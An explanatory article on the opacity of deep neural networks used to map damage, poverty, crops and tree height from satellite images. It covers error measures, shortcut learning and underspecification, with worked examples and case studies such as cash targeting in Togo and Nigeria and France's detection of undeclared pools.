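# Opaque neural networks in high-stakes mapping: what visual inspection misses and how such models can be audited

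## How a network turns images into a map, and how the map can be wrong

Governments, aid agencies and researchers use deep neural networks to turn satellite and aerial images into maps of where forest has disappeared, which villages are poor, what farmers are growing, or which buildings a disaster has destroyed. A deep neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match labels that people have supplied. People can see the inputs and outputs, but they cannot work out the rule that links them by reading the weights. This is called opacity. It matters most when a map informs decisions about people, such as relief payments or tax bills, because a map can look right and still be wrong in a consistent direction.

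### From pixels to classes

A computer stores a satellite image as a block of numbers with a width, a height and a depth. The depth is the number of bands, each recording one range of wavelengths. An ordinary photograph has three bands. The European satellite mission Sentinel-2 records 13, some of them in infrared light, and its sister mission Sentinel-1 supplies two channels of radar. Pixel size varies far more, from 0.3 metres for the satellite WorldView-3 to 500 metres for MODIS, an instrument that covers huge areas every day (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, *Mission Critical*, 2024). Sentinel-2's smallest pixels are 10 metres across, about the size of a small house, so mapping damage building by building requires sharper images.

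Suppose an earthquake strikes a city of 100,000 buildings, and an agency wants a map of the ones it destroyed. Analysts first outline a few thousand buildings in images from before and after the earthquake and label each as destroyed or standing. Such labels are scarce in nearly all work of this kind. Field visits are expensive, and the resulting datasets tend to be small and clustered in space, as Rolf and colleagues point out. Large datasets that experts label from images are skewed towards populous areas of the Global North.

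The agency then trains a segmentation network, which is a network that gives every pixel its own answer. In a common design, the early layers slide small filters over the image. Each filter multiplies a patch of, say, 3 × 3 pixels by a set of weights and adds up the results, so that it responds to an edge or a texture. Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones while shrinking the grid, which brings in the surroundings of each pixel. A last group of layers enlarges the grid back to full size. What comes out is one score per class for each pixel, and a standard formula turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

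$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

A pixel with a score of 2.0 for "destroyed" and 1.0 for "standing" gets $p = 0.73$ for "destroyed". During training, a loss function gives each labelled pixel a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the value for the correct class, and the training procedure adjusts all the weights many thousands of times to lower the total penalty. This does not guarantee that 73 out of 100 pixels with $p = 0.73$ show destroyed buildings, so $p$ should be read as a score between zero and one.

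Someone has to choose a threshold to produce the map. The agency might average $p$ over each building's outline and flag every building whose average is above 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would reduce false alarms but miss more destroyed buildings. The agency can't determine from the images which threshold is better.

The trained network then runs over the whole area, most of which nobody has labelled. Rolf and colleagues estimate that the world's land covers nearly 1.5 trillion 10-metre pixels. Even a careful global project checks only a tiny fraction of them.

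### Maps from ready-made embeddings

A newer method avoids training a large network for each map. One team trains a general network on satellite data from around the world, then uses it to produce an embedding for every place, a list of numbers that summarises what the satellites recorded there. The team publishes the embeddings, and mapmakers download them and train only a small classifier on them.

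*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Google DeepMind released in July 2025. It has an embedding of 64 numbers, stored in 64 bytes, for each 10-metre square of land and each year from 2017 to 2024. The network behind it has about 480 million weights and was trained to produce embeddings from which another part of the model could reconstruct the optical, radar, laser and climate records for the place. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025) reports over 1.4 trillion embeddings per year of data and lists the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization as a user.

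The classifier on top can be very simple. It can copy the label of the labelled place whose embedding is closest to the new place's, or it can compute a weighted sum of the 64 numbers for each class and pick the class with the highest sum. The weights for the second method would fit on a page, but reading them would explain little because no one has given the 64 numbers a meaning.

Brown and colleagues, who developed the embeddings, tested them on 15 mapping tasks. With at most 300 labels per class, the embeddings cut error by about 23.9% on average against the next-best method for each task. The advantage shrank to 10.4% with ten labels per class and to about 4% with one. For detecting changes in land cover, the task closest to damage mapping, the embeddings reached 78.4% balanced accuracy (the share of each class's true cases that the model gets right, averaged over the classes), against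 72.0% for the runner-up.

A rival comes from a team led from the University of Cambridge. Jaffer, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *TESSERA*, publish 128 numbers per 10-metre pixel, computed from Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 alone, together with the network's weights. Their training procedure draws two random sets of 40 observations from a year's record of the same pixel, summarises each, and penalises the network when the summaries disagree. The main part of the penalty is

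$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across many pixels, between the $i$-th number of one summary and the $j$-th number of the other. (The team computes it on an enlarged copy of the summaries, which it discards after training.) The first term makes the embedding indifferent to which days happened to be cloudy. The second stops the numbers from duplicating each other.

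Jaffer and colleagues report that TESSERA scored 66 and AlphaEarth 37 when mapping Austrian crops with 1% of the labels. The score is out of 100 and falls with both false alarms and misses. On a German tree-species task with all the labels, the gap was about one point, 78 to 77. Each team's model comes out ahead in that team's own comparison, and the size of the lead depends heavily on the task and the number of labels.

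A yearly summary blends the months before a sudden event with the months after it, so the agency in the earthquake example would probably still train its own network on before-and-after images. Many maps also now share one upstream network. If that network gives two kinds of roof nearly the same embedding, every map built on it will tend to confuse them, and collecting more labels downstream will do little to separate them.

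### Decisions that rest on maps

Togo used a satellite-based map to help decide who could get cash during the Covid pandemic. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how a research team worked with the government on the rural phase of the programme, called Novissi, which paid roughly $10 every two weeks by mobile phone. The government wanted to reach the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, but had no recent survey that could rank them. The team instead used a public wealth map, whose makers had trained deep-learning models on household surveys from neighbouring countries and then estimated the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo. The team ranked the cantons by the average wealth of their squares, weighted by population, and then used phone records to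 identify the poorest subscribers within the chosen cantons.

This phase therefore used the map to choose cantons and the phone data to choose people within them. A destitute family in the canton ranked 101st on the map could get nothing from it, whatever the family's phone records looked like. Aiken and colleagues compared the canton estimates with average consumption in a national survey and found a correlation of 0.57, so the map accounted for about a third of the variation between cantons. The true agreement may well be better, because the survey was not designed to represent single cantons and its averages are noisy.

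The same study reports an exclusion error of 53%, meaning that the programme's method missed more than half of the poorest 29% of phone subscribers in the eligible cantons. That error came from the phone step, not the satellite map. Other people missed out for reasons unrelated to either model. Applicants needed a voter card and a SIM card, and had to complete a registration menu, which more than a quarter of those who tried failed to do.

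In *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, Smythe and Blumenstock (2022) report that Nigeria's government used their satellite-based map more directly, to target a cash programme for the urban poor. The programme began paying the first of an eventual one million recipients in January 2021. The household survey that supplied the training labels had visited only 13.8% of the country's 8,808 wards, and the map was the only ward-level estimate for the rest. In the design they tested, every household in a selected ward gets the benefit and no household elsewhere does, so it misses poor people in wards that look prosperous in satellite images.

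In France, the same kind of technology can raise the taxes of the people it flags. The Star's *France taxman deploys AI spy to spot hidden swimming pools* (2022) reports that the tax authority used software from Google and Capgemini to find pools in aerial photographs of nine departments, then compared the results with property records. According to The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, the trial found 20,356 undeclared pools and brought in almost €10 million in tax, and tax officials check the images, with "a very low level of error". But The Local reports that a tax office worker in Bouches-du-Rhône said error rates in his department were about 30%, often because the software mistook above-ground or temporary pools for permanent ones. In the trial, owners received a letter asking for details, so those wrongly flagged had to respond. If nobody caught the mistake, they could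 owe tax on a pool that was not taxable. The Connexion's *French tax authorities expand AI checks for undeclared property expansions* reports that the authority has since turned to sheds and verandas, from which it hopes to recover around €100 million.

### Kinds of error

The error rates "about 30%" and "very low" could both be true, because neither account gives a denominator. Thirty per cent of the pools that the software flagged differs from 30% of all the pools in the department, and the rate also changes when officials discard bad flags. Mapmakers use a few terms to distinguish these rates.

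A commission error is a false alarm, where the map puts a place in a class it does not belong to. An omission error is a miss, where the map leaves a place out of a class it belongs to. User's accuracy is the share of places mapped as a class that truly belong to it, which matters to someone visiting the places the map flags. Producer's accuracy is the share of places truly in a class that the map assigns to it. Measuring any of these requires reference labels, which stand in for the truth and come from field visits, surveys or careful reading of sharper images.

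User's accuracy and producer's accuracy can differ widely. Smythe and Blumenstock simulated a Nigerian programme with about 7.3 million transfers and checked it against a separate survey of 22,110 households. About 6.75 million transfers went to poor people and 0.6 million to others, so the user's accuracy was 92%. But Nigeria had about 73.5 million poor people, so the producer's accuracy was only 9%. Most of that shortfall came from the budget, which covered only a tenth of the poor, so even a perfect map could not have removed it.

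Errors also differ in whether they cancel when averaged. Random errors fall on either side of the truth, and if they are independent, their average over $n$ cases shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Systematic errors go in the same direction under the same conditions, so averaging does not remove them. Kondmann and Zhu (2021), in *Under the Radar*, found an example in India when they predicted village poverty from night-time lights, using two methods simpler than neural networks. For villages with many members of scheduled tribes, a historically marginalised group, the predicted poverty rate was 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points higher than for matched villages with the same actual poverty. For scheduled castes, another such group, it was 0.3 to 0.4 points lower. Judging by the spread of poverty rates and the share of it that their better model explained, a typical prediction was off by roughly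 18 points, so a one-point bias would be impossible to notice in a single village. Over 10,000 villages, independent errors of 18 points would average out to about 0.2 points, while the bias would still be one point.

### The earthquake example in numbers

In the invented city, the network flags 10,000 of the 100,000 buildings as destroyed. The truth, which a real agency would not know, is as follows.

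| | Destroyed on the ground | Standing on the ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as destroyed | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,600 | 86,400 | 90,000 |
| Total | 11,600 | 88,400 | 100,000 |

User's accuracy for the destroyed class is 8,000 / 10,000, or 80%, so a crew sent to a flagged building finds rubble four times out of five. Producer's accuracy is 8,000 / 11,600, or 69%. The map shows the other 31% of destroyed buildings, 3,600 of them, as standing, and the households that lived there may wait for help.

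Overall accuracy is the share of all buildings that the map gets right, which here is (8,000 + 86,400) / 100,000, or 94.4%. The figure is high mostly because most buildings survived. A map that flagged no buildings would score 88.4%. Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms, so any map of these buildings with 5,600 errors would score 94.4%. If all the errors were misses, the map would find barely half of the destroyed buildings (6,000 of 11,600), whereas if all were false alarms, it would find every one.

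Overall accuracy can even be higher at the wrong threshold. If the agency lowers the threshold and flags another 2,000 buildings, of which 900 turn out to be destroyed, producer's accuracy rises to 77% and user's accuracy falls to 74%. Overall accuracy falls slightly, to 94.2%, although rescuers now have 900 more destroyed buildings on their list.

The table also doesn't show where the 3,600 misses are. They might be scattered roughly at random across the city, or most of them might be buildings whose lower floors collapsed while the roof came down in one piece, so that they still look intact from above. In the second case, a district with many buildings prone to this kind of collapse would get too little help every time the agency used the map, but the four counts would be the same as if the misses were random. A real agency would also have to estimate the counts from reference data on a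 random sample of buildings.

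## Why the network's rule cannot be read from its weights

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in systems that classify and rank people, such as credit scoring. The first is secrecy, where a company or government withholds the system. The second is lack of technical skill, where the code is open but most of the people it affects can't read it. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason, so even a specialist with full access cannot turn the calculation into reasons a person would recognise.

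A pool owner in France who gets a letter from the tax office may face all three. Publishing the code and weights would end most of the secrecy, although the rule also depends on the training images and labels, which a company could still withhold. A hired specialist could make up for the owner's lack of skill. The mismatch would remain, even for the developers. *Is it ethical to avoid error analysis?* (García-Martín and Lavesson, 2017) points out that secrecy doesn't stop developers from examining their own model, but the mismatch makes it hard for them to explain its errors.

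### Millions of weights without fixed roles

Consider one ordinary layer of 3 × 3 filters in a segmentation network, which takes in 64 numbers, or channels, at each position and produces 64 new ones. Each new channel needs its own filter, with 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights and one extra number that the layer adds to the result. The layer therefore has

$$64 \times (3 \times 3 \times 64 + 1) = 36{,}928$$

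adjustable numbers, or parameters. Suppose the agency in the earthquake example uses U-Net, a common segmentation design, with six input bands (a three-band photograph from before the earthquake and one from after) and two output classes. As the grid shrinks, the number of channels doubles in steps from 64 to 1,024, and a layer with twice as many channels going in and coming out has about four times as many parameters.

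| Part of the network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Ten 3 × 3 layers while the grid shrinks | 18,844,928 |
| Four layers that enlarge the grid | 2,786,240 |
| Eight 3 × 3 layers between and after the enlargements | 9,402,240 |
| Final layer, giving two scores per pixel | 130 |
| Total | 31,033,538 |

Someone reading one number per second, day and night, would need 359 days. AlphaEarth's network, with about 480 million weights, would take 15 years.

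Even a large network's rule could be read from its weights if each weight always had the same effect. In a plain weighted sum, for example, a positive weight on infrared brightness means that brighter infrared raises the score, whatever else is in the image. In a deep network, each layer usually sets its negative results to zero before passing them on, so a weight that matters for one image may have no effect on another. At a single position, 64 channels allow $2^{64}$ combinations of zero and non-zero values, and the next layer has its own combinations.

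A weight's position in the file has no meaning either. If an engineer swaps two of the 64 filters in a layer and makes the matching swap in the next layer, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. A layer's filters can be arranged in more than $10^{89}$ orders, all of which give the same map.

### Concepts that share units

Training does not push a network to use one channel, or unit, only for rubble and another only for shadow, although that would make its rule easier to read. The loss function penalises only the final scores, and sharing units between concepts lets a network represent more concepts than it has units.

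Suppose two units have to represent three things. Rubble gives them the values (1, 0), bare soil gives (−0.5, 0.87) and shadow gives (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit responds to all three, and the second responds to both soil and shadow. A later layer can still detect soil by computing −0.5 times the first unit plus 0.87 times the second. The result is about 1 for soil and about −0.5 for rubble or shadow, and the layer then sets negative results to zero. This works well when only one of the three is present. If rubble lies on bare soil, the values add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for rubble and soil both fall to about 0.5. The network would then be more likely to miss destroyed buildings on bare ground, and nobody would find this weakness by looking at any single weight.

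Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this kind of mixing in AlphaEarth's embeddings. They tested how well each of the 64 numbers, on its own, separated the pixels of a mapped class, such as cropland, from other pixels. They counted a number as aligned with a class if its value was higher for a random pixel of the class than for a random other pixel at least 65% of the time, or lower at least 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The median number was aligned with 12 of 20 groups of classes. The 65% threshold is low and some classes tend to occur in the same regions, so the 12 groups may be more related than they sound, but a number that separates so many of them is very unlikely to have a simple name.

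*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026), by contrast, reports that the signal for cropland in AlphaEarth is spread thinly over many of the 64 numbers, yet the resulting map was good. It agreed with the joint judgement of two human interpreters at 95.3% of the points they checked, compared with 91.7% for the crop map that supplied its training labels.

### Embeddings made by someone else

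For a mapmaker who downloads embeddings, there is also a mathematical reason why the individual numbers have no meaning of their own. Let $e$ be a place's embedding and $w$ the weights that a simple classifier gives to the 64 numbers, so that the score is $w \cdot e$. If the publisher had rotated every embedding by the same rotation $R$, each of the 64 numbers would have become a blend of the old ones. The mapmaker could have used the weights $Rw$ and obtained the same map, because

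$$(Rw) \cdot (Re) = w \cdot e$$

Rotation also preserves the distances between embeddings, so copying each place's label from the labelled place with the nearest embedding would produce the same map. Infinitely many rotated sets of 64 numbers are equally useful for these purposes.

The mapmaker may also be unable to experiment on the network that made the embeddings. Corley, Robinson and colleagues (2026) note in *From Pixels to Patches* that people increasingly download and reuse embeddings without access to that network. These users cannot, for example, add artificial haze to an image and see how the embedding changes. TESSERA's weights are published, so mapmakers with the necessary skill and computing power can run such tests on it.

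Some details of how the embeddings were made affect the maps built from them. According to Benson and colleagues, AlphaEarth's embedding of a pixel also depends on the surrounding pixels, whereas TESSERA uses only the pixel's own record. They also describe how one number could stand for deciduous forest in the region with labels and for irrigated cropland elsewhere. A forest map trained in the first region would then mislabel the second region's cropland as forest. Because the two kinds of pixel would have similar embeddings, a check for unfamiliar inputs could miss the error.

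Embeddings may also contain information about where a place is. *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026) tests this by trying to predict coordinates from the embeddings of solar farms, whose surfaces should look similar everywhere. Accuracy on a mapping task doesn't reveal how much location information the embeddings hold. If they hold a lot, a poverty classifier could score well by reproducing which regions were poor in the survey, but it would then miss a village that had become poor since.

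### Shortcuts

A classifier like that would be using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the map is meant to show. Suppose the satellite passed over the worst-hit districts of the earthquake city on a hazy morning and over the rest on a clear day. Analysts label 1,000 destroyed buildings, 900 of them under haze, and 1,000 standing buildings, 100 of them under haze. The rule "haze means destroyed" gets 1,800 of the 2,000 right without using anything about the buildings. If the agency sets aside a random quarter of the labels for testing, the rule will score about 90% on those too. In another city with equal numbers of destroyed and standing buildings, where haze covers the same share of each, it would score only about 50%.

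A real network would probably combine haze with genuine signs of rubble, which would make the fault harder to notice. Haze would raise the score of every building beneath it, so false alarms would cluster in hazy, lightly damaged districts and missed damage in clear, heavily damaged ones. Season, sensor and roof material can have the same effect. If most of the collapsed buildings in the training data had tiled roofs, the network might give low scores to collapsed buildings with metal roofs. These cues often change in practice. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) lists seasons, ageing sensors and cloud among the changes that occur even within one satellite source's images.

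A network is especially likely to use a building's surroundings as a cue because damage clusters. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) explains that neighbouring objects usually share a class, so context helps on average but misleads when a building differs from its neighbours. A network that relied on context would tend to miss a single collapsed house in an intact street and to flag a sound house among ruins as damaged. In these cases it can outline the building correctly but assign the wrong class, a failure that *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) studies in segmentation networks.

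Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from the people around it. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the name to image classifiers. Their best-known case came from a standard photograph collection. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that about a fifth of the horse pictures in that collection had a watermark in the lower left corner. A classifier could recognise these pictures by the watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the shortcut worked there too. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), test data often contain the same shortcuts as training data, which makes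 average accuracy overstate how well a model will do elsewhere.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues extended the finding to models trained without labels for a particular task, as TESSERA was, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in a journal in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*). They took a network pretrained on medical images and trained a small classifier on its embeddings to detect Covid in chest X-rays, much as a mapmaker trains one on AlphaEarth. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6%. It was right about every scan from a large archive that predated Covid, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the Covid-free scans from the other, more varied source. A heatmap method for pairs of images showed that the network's embeddings of Covid scans were similar largely because of writing on the scans, so the classifier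 had inherited the fault from the pretrained network.

The same team found that an apparently harmless change in image processing could expose a shortcut. A simple detector missed 4% of manufacturing defects in the original test and 26% after the researchers switched to a better resizing method, which smoothed away fine detail the detector had been using. Mapmakers routinely resize satellite images to line up images from sensors with different pixel sizes.

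A cue found inside a network may not affect the map. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a cue a model encodes from one it relies on. An embedding might record haze while the classifier on top gives it no weight. To test for reliance, the agency would have to change the haze, keep the buildings the same and see whether the flags change.

### Equal scores, different rules

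In the haze example, the training data favour the wrong rule. Sometimes they favour no rule in particular. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on data like the training data. If $R(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on such data and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, these models form the set

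$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

The network that training produces can depend on the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such as the starting weights. Networks trained from different seeds can be indistinguishable on an ordinary test, yet may behave differently under conditions it doesn't cover.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks of the same design on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated one. Most of this drop in accuracy was common to all 50 networks. The standard deviation varied by test, and was only 0.3 points when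 the researchers altered the brightness.

Their experiment with eye scans more closely resembles a change of satellite, because it tested networks on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The ten networks, trained to detect diabetic eye disease, differed only in the random start of their last training stage. Their performance varied more on the new type of camera than on the standard test. Two of them gave scores that matched actual disease rates about equally well on four familiar types of camera, but one matched clearly better than the other on the new type.

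In the earthquake example, two training runs could each produce a map with 2,000 false alarms and 3,600 misses. Both maps would be 94.4% accurate, but they could disagree about up to 11,200 buildings if they had no errors in common. A household's place on the relief list could then depend on a random seed. Even when two runs flag the same building, one may be responding to rubble and the other to haze. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity and measures it by how much two models' lists of most important inputs overlap.

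Training the network several times and comparing the maps is a useful check, but agreement doesn't show that the maps are right. If nearly all the labelled destroyed buildings are under haze, every run may learn to treat haze as a sign of destruction.

The evidence from overhead images is less direct. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) examined 50 instances of a radar-image classifier that performed very well on average, and used the internal numbers of four of them to judge which images were unlike the training data. In one set of 1,345 images, 48% were outliers according to one instance and 92% according to another. This test measures how unfamiliar an image is, not which class it belongs to, but an agency might use such a measure to decide where to distrust a map. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared different pretrained networks for satellite images,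 rather than repeated runs of one, and found that their ranking changed substantially under most of the altered conditions it tried, so the best network on clean test images may not be the best on hazy ones.

### Whether reliability can replace explanation

Agencies rely on experienced analysts who may be unable to say how they tell a collapsed roof from a cluttered one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers explained how it works. By the same reasoning, an agency can trust a map if the network has a good record of being right, even if no one can state its rule. García-Martín and Lavesson similarly advise testing a deep network's outputs on chosen inputs and putting more effort into evaluation if its mechanism is unreadable. Most researchers in the field already work without explanations. Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Black-Box*, count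 about 70 machine-learning papers on satellite and aerial images for every one on explaining such models.

This view has a lot of merit. A readable rule, such as "flag every tiled roof", may still be a bad one. Even a perfect explanation of the network would not help find buildings whose lower floors collapsed under an intact roof if nothing in the image shows the damage. The cropland map in Maine is some evidence that people can do accurate work with numbers nobody can interpret.

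But a damage-mapping network is harder to test than an instrument. The maker of a thermometer checks it at a few temperatures and can rely on physics for those in between. Nobody has a comparable theory for the network, so good results in two cities don't guarantee good results in a third. The tests have to cover the conditions in which people will use the map. D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to do this: splitting the results by group, testing under changed conditions, and changing something in an image that shouldn't affect the output to see whether it does. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) applies this approach to maps of rooftop solar panels. To separate the effects of provider, pixel size and location, it tests one network on images of the same panels from another provider, on sharper images from the original provider, and on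 images from outside France.

A good average can also hide frequent errors on a small group. García-Martín and Lavesson borrow the example of a system that is 95% accurate at telling real user names from fake ones but only 50% accurate on names from outside the United States. Both figures would hold if 90% of the names were American and the system got all of those right. Suppose 2% of buildings in the earthquake city have an unusual roof and the network misclassifies 40% of them. Those errors would add only 0.8 percentage points to the overall error rate, and a random test of 1,000 buildings would include about 20 with unusual roofs.

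The record also has to come from the particular trained network, because retraining with the same code and data may produce a network that behaves differently. If a supplier retrains its network every year, each new version needs its own test.

Published tests often fall short of this. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026) reviewed 137 studies and found that the main test was a random split of the available data in 35.0% of them, a new event in 22.6% and a new sensor in 1.5%. However, 71.5% of the studies reported at least one experiment on unfamiliar data. A random split is also a fair test of how well a model fills gaps within familiar data. Scores are hard to compare as well. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers and found 47 cases in which papers reported results at least five points apart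 for what they described as the same model and group of benchmarks. The gap was at least ten points in 18 of these cases.

The reliability view is weakest just after a disaster, when the agency needs a map within days but has no reference data from the new earthquake. It can send crews to a random sample of buildings and begin a record for this map, but until they report back it has only the network's results from earlier earthquakes. Those results are good evidence if the new earthquake resembles the earlier ones in the ways that affect the network's output. To judge that, the agency needs some idea of which cues the network uses, since a change in the weather would affect a network that relies on haze much more than one that relies on rubble.

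## What a person can and cannot learn by looking at the finished map

An agency can compare a new damage map with satellite images well before the first field reports arrive. This visual inspection can expose a badly broken map in minutes at almost no cost, but a map can pass it and still be seriously wrong. Mapmakers were slow to adopt more rigorous checks. Congalton (2001), in *Accuracy assessment and validation of remotely sensed and other spatial information*, recalls that in the 1970s only a few researchers dared to question the accuracy of maps made from Landsat, the American satellite series. Tables that count the errors in each class became common in the 1980s, and by the 1990s most maps made from satellite and aerial images had to meet a minimum accuracy standard.

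### Faults that stand out

The easiest errors to see are those in places where the mapped feature can't exist. *The 'ground truth' gap* (Moulin, 2026) shows deforestation alerts scattered across a lake. Forest doesn't grow on open water, so anyone can tell the alerts are false. Moulin lists four common causes: changes in water level, leftover haze or cloud shadow, sunlight glinting off the water, and an outdated outline of the lake. Her article is an opinion piece by someone who works in the industry, and it gives no error rates. But it explains why such errors matter. A company that sees a false alert may suspend purchases from a farmer who has cleared no forest.

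The alerts on the lake may also point to errors elsewhere. If haze caused them, it may also have caused false alerts over the nearby forest, where they would look like real clearings. Sun glint or an outdated shoreline would mostly affect the water and its edges. If a mapmaker deletes every alert on water without finding the cause, the map will look more convincing but still contain any false alerts on land.

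Seams are another visible fault. A network usually processes a large area in pieces, and the images may come from different days. If a straight line crosses the city with many more flags on one side than the other, the likely cause is the processing or a change of image, since earthquake damage doesn't follow tile edges. Mapmakers often smooth these lines away. *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* (2026) describes one method, used for a map of Brazilian forest. The network runs on square windows that overlap by half, and the software averages the overlapping results, giving little weight to the borders of each window, where the network has less context. But if one window gives a building a score of 0.2 for "destroyed" and the next gives it 0.8, averaging them equally produces 0.5, and a viewer can't see that the scores differed.

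People are also good at noticing when two layers don't line up, provided there are sharp features to compare. If every building outline lies three metres east of its roof, a person will see the error within seconds. Such misalignment is common in the data that networks learn from. *CHMv2* (Brandt, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a global map of tree height from Meta and the World Resources Institute. The team trained its network on pairs of satellite images and laser measurements. In one of its two main training sets, 53% of the pairs were misaligned by at least five pixels before the team corrected them. In dense forest, with no roofs or roads to compare, a person would have trouble seeing a shift of that size.

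The best reason to look at a map is to find faults nobody thought to measure. When Brandt and colleagues compared several loss functions, the one that scored best for sharp edges also left a grid pattern on the map. None of their numerical scores measured grids, so they recorded the pattern with a tick or a cross in a separate column. They also found trees mapped on water, because choppy water can look like forest with snow on the ground. Laser surveys rarely cover open water, so comparing the map with laser data would have offered few chances to catch this error. The team added about 3,500 images of water and shorelines to the training data, labeled with a height of zero.

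The Brazilian map has a similar gap in its tests. Its makers tested it mainly on forest, and they warn that its heights over pasture, crops and towns remain essentially unvalidated. Someone using it in a town can still check by eye whether it shows tall trees on warehouse roofs.

### A sharp map with the wrong heights

A map can show individual tree crowns clearly and still get their heights wrong. In *Comparison of three global canopy height maps*, Moudrý, Gábor and colleagues (2024) checked three maps against laser measurements from aircraft, including the first version of the Meta map, which has pixels about a metre wide. The Meta map's root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes, ranged from 10 to 17 metres across the test areas, and its heights were consistently too low. All three maps also considerably understated how much canopy height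 varies. They were good enough for simple comparisons between tree height and where a species lives, but much less useful for species that depend on a mixture of tall and short trees.

Brandt and colleagues report that the second version, CHMv2, has an average error of 3.0 metres on their laser test set, down from 4.3 for the first version. They say it shows crowns, gaps and forest edges more clearly but still underestimates the very tallest canopy.

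Part of the sharpness comes from a term in the loss function that compares edges in the predicted and measured maps. Before making the comparison, it takes the logarithm of each height $h$ and subtracts the average logarithm over the image. Suppose every predicted height is multiplied by the same number $c$. Then

$$\log(ch) - \overline{\log(ch)} = \log h - \overline{\log h}$$

because $\log c$ appears in both terms on the left and cancels. A map in which every tree is 40% too short would therefore get the same edge penalty as one with the right heights. Other terms in the loss do penalise wrong heights, so the network can't ignore them. Still, sharpness and accuracy can pull in different directions. In one of the team's comparisons, a recipe without an edge term had an average error of 1.35 metres, while the sharper recipe that the team preferred had an average error of 1.38. The difference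 is tiny, but the sharper map was not the more accurate one.

The Atlantic Forest researchers checked CHMv2 against laser surveys of their region while comparing it with a rival map they had made themselves. The largest error was at Rio Claro, a state forest with old eucalyptus stands, some close to a century old. CHMv2 gave an average height of 16.4 metres there, while the laser survey gave 28.3. In the laser survey, 49.4% of the 10-metre squares were taller than 30 metres, compared with only 0.5% on the map. The satellite images behind CHMv2 at this site dated from 2019, several years before the laser survey. Growth may therefore account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the trees were old and the error was largest where they were tallest.

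The underestimate at Rio Claro was large enough to show up in a simple average, but across the researchers' test areas in São Paulo state, CHMv2's overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, leaving an average error close to zero. It made forest below 10 metres about 1.5 metres too tall and forest above 40 metres about 19 metres too short. The researchers' own map had the same pattern, with smaller errors in each height class. Predictions pulled towards the average are common in this kind of mapping, and they don't make a map look strange because tall forest still appears taller than short forest.

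Colour can make errors in height harder to see, because mapping software often stretches its colour scale to fit the values in the map. The tallest trees then appear dark green whether their mapped height is 25 metres or 45. Someone comparing the map with a photograph taken from straight above can check where the trees are and perhaps which are taller, but not how tall they are, because the photograph has no height scale.

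Some errors look like real features. At a coastal site in Bahia, CHMv2 gave heights below one metre to 3,950 squares where the laser measured canopy taller than 10 metres. These were 0.9% of the squares, and on a map they could easily pass for small clearings. At Rio Claro, CHMv2 matched the laser best when shifted by one 10-metre square. The shift raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.72, but the average height stayed almost 12 metres too low. Someone who noticed and fixed the misalignment might have thought the map was now right.

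Height errors grow when people use the map to estimate carbon. The Atlantic Forest researchers fitted a curve to 124 field plots, in which carbon per hectare is proportional to height raised to the power 1.645. If a stand is 28.3 metres tall and the map puts it at 16.4, the estimate falls to

$$\left(\frac{16.4}{28.3}\right)^{1.645} \approx 0.41$$

or 41% of what the curve gives for the true height. This is only an illustration, because the tallest plot was 24 metres and the curve describes native forest, not eucalyptus. But it means that a 42% error in height can become a 59% error in carbon without anything on the map looking out of place.

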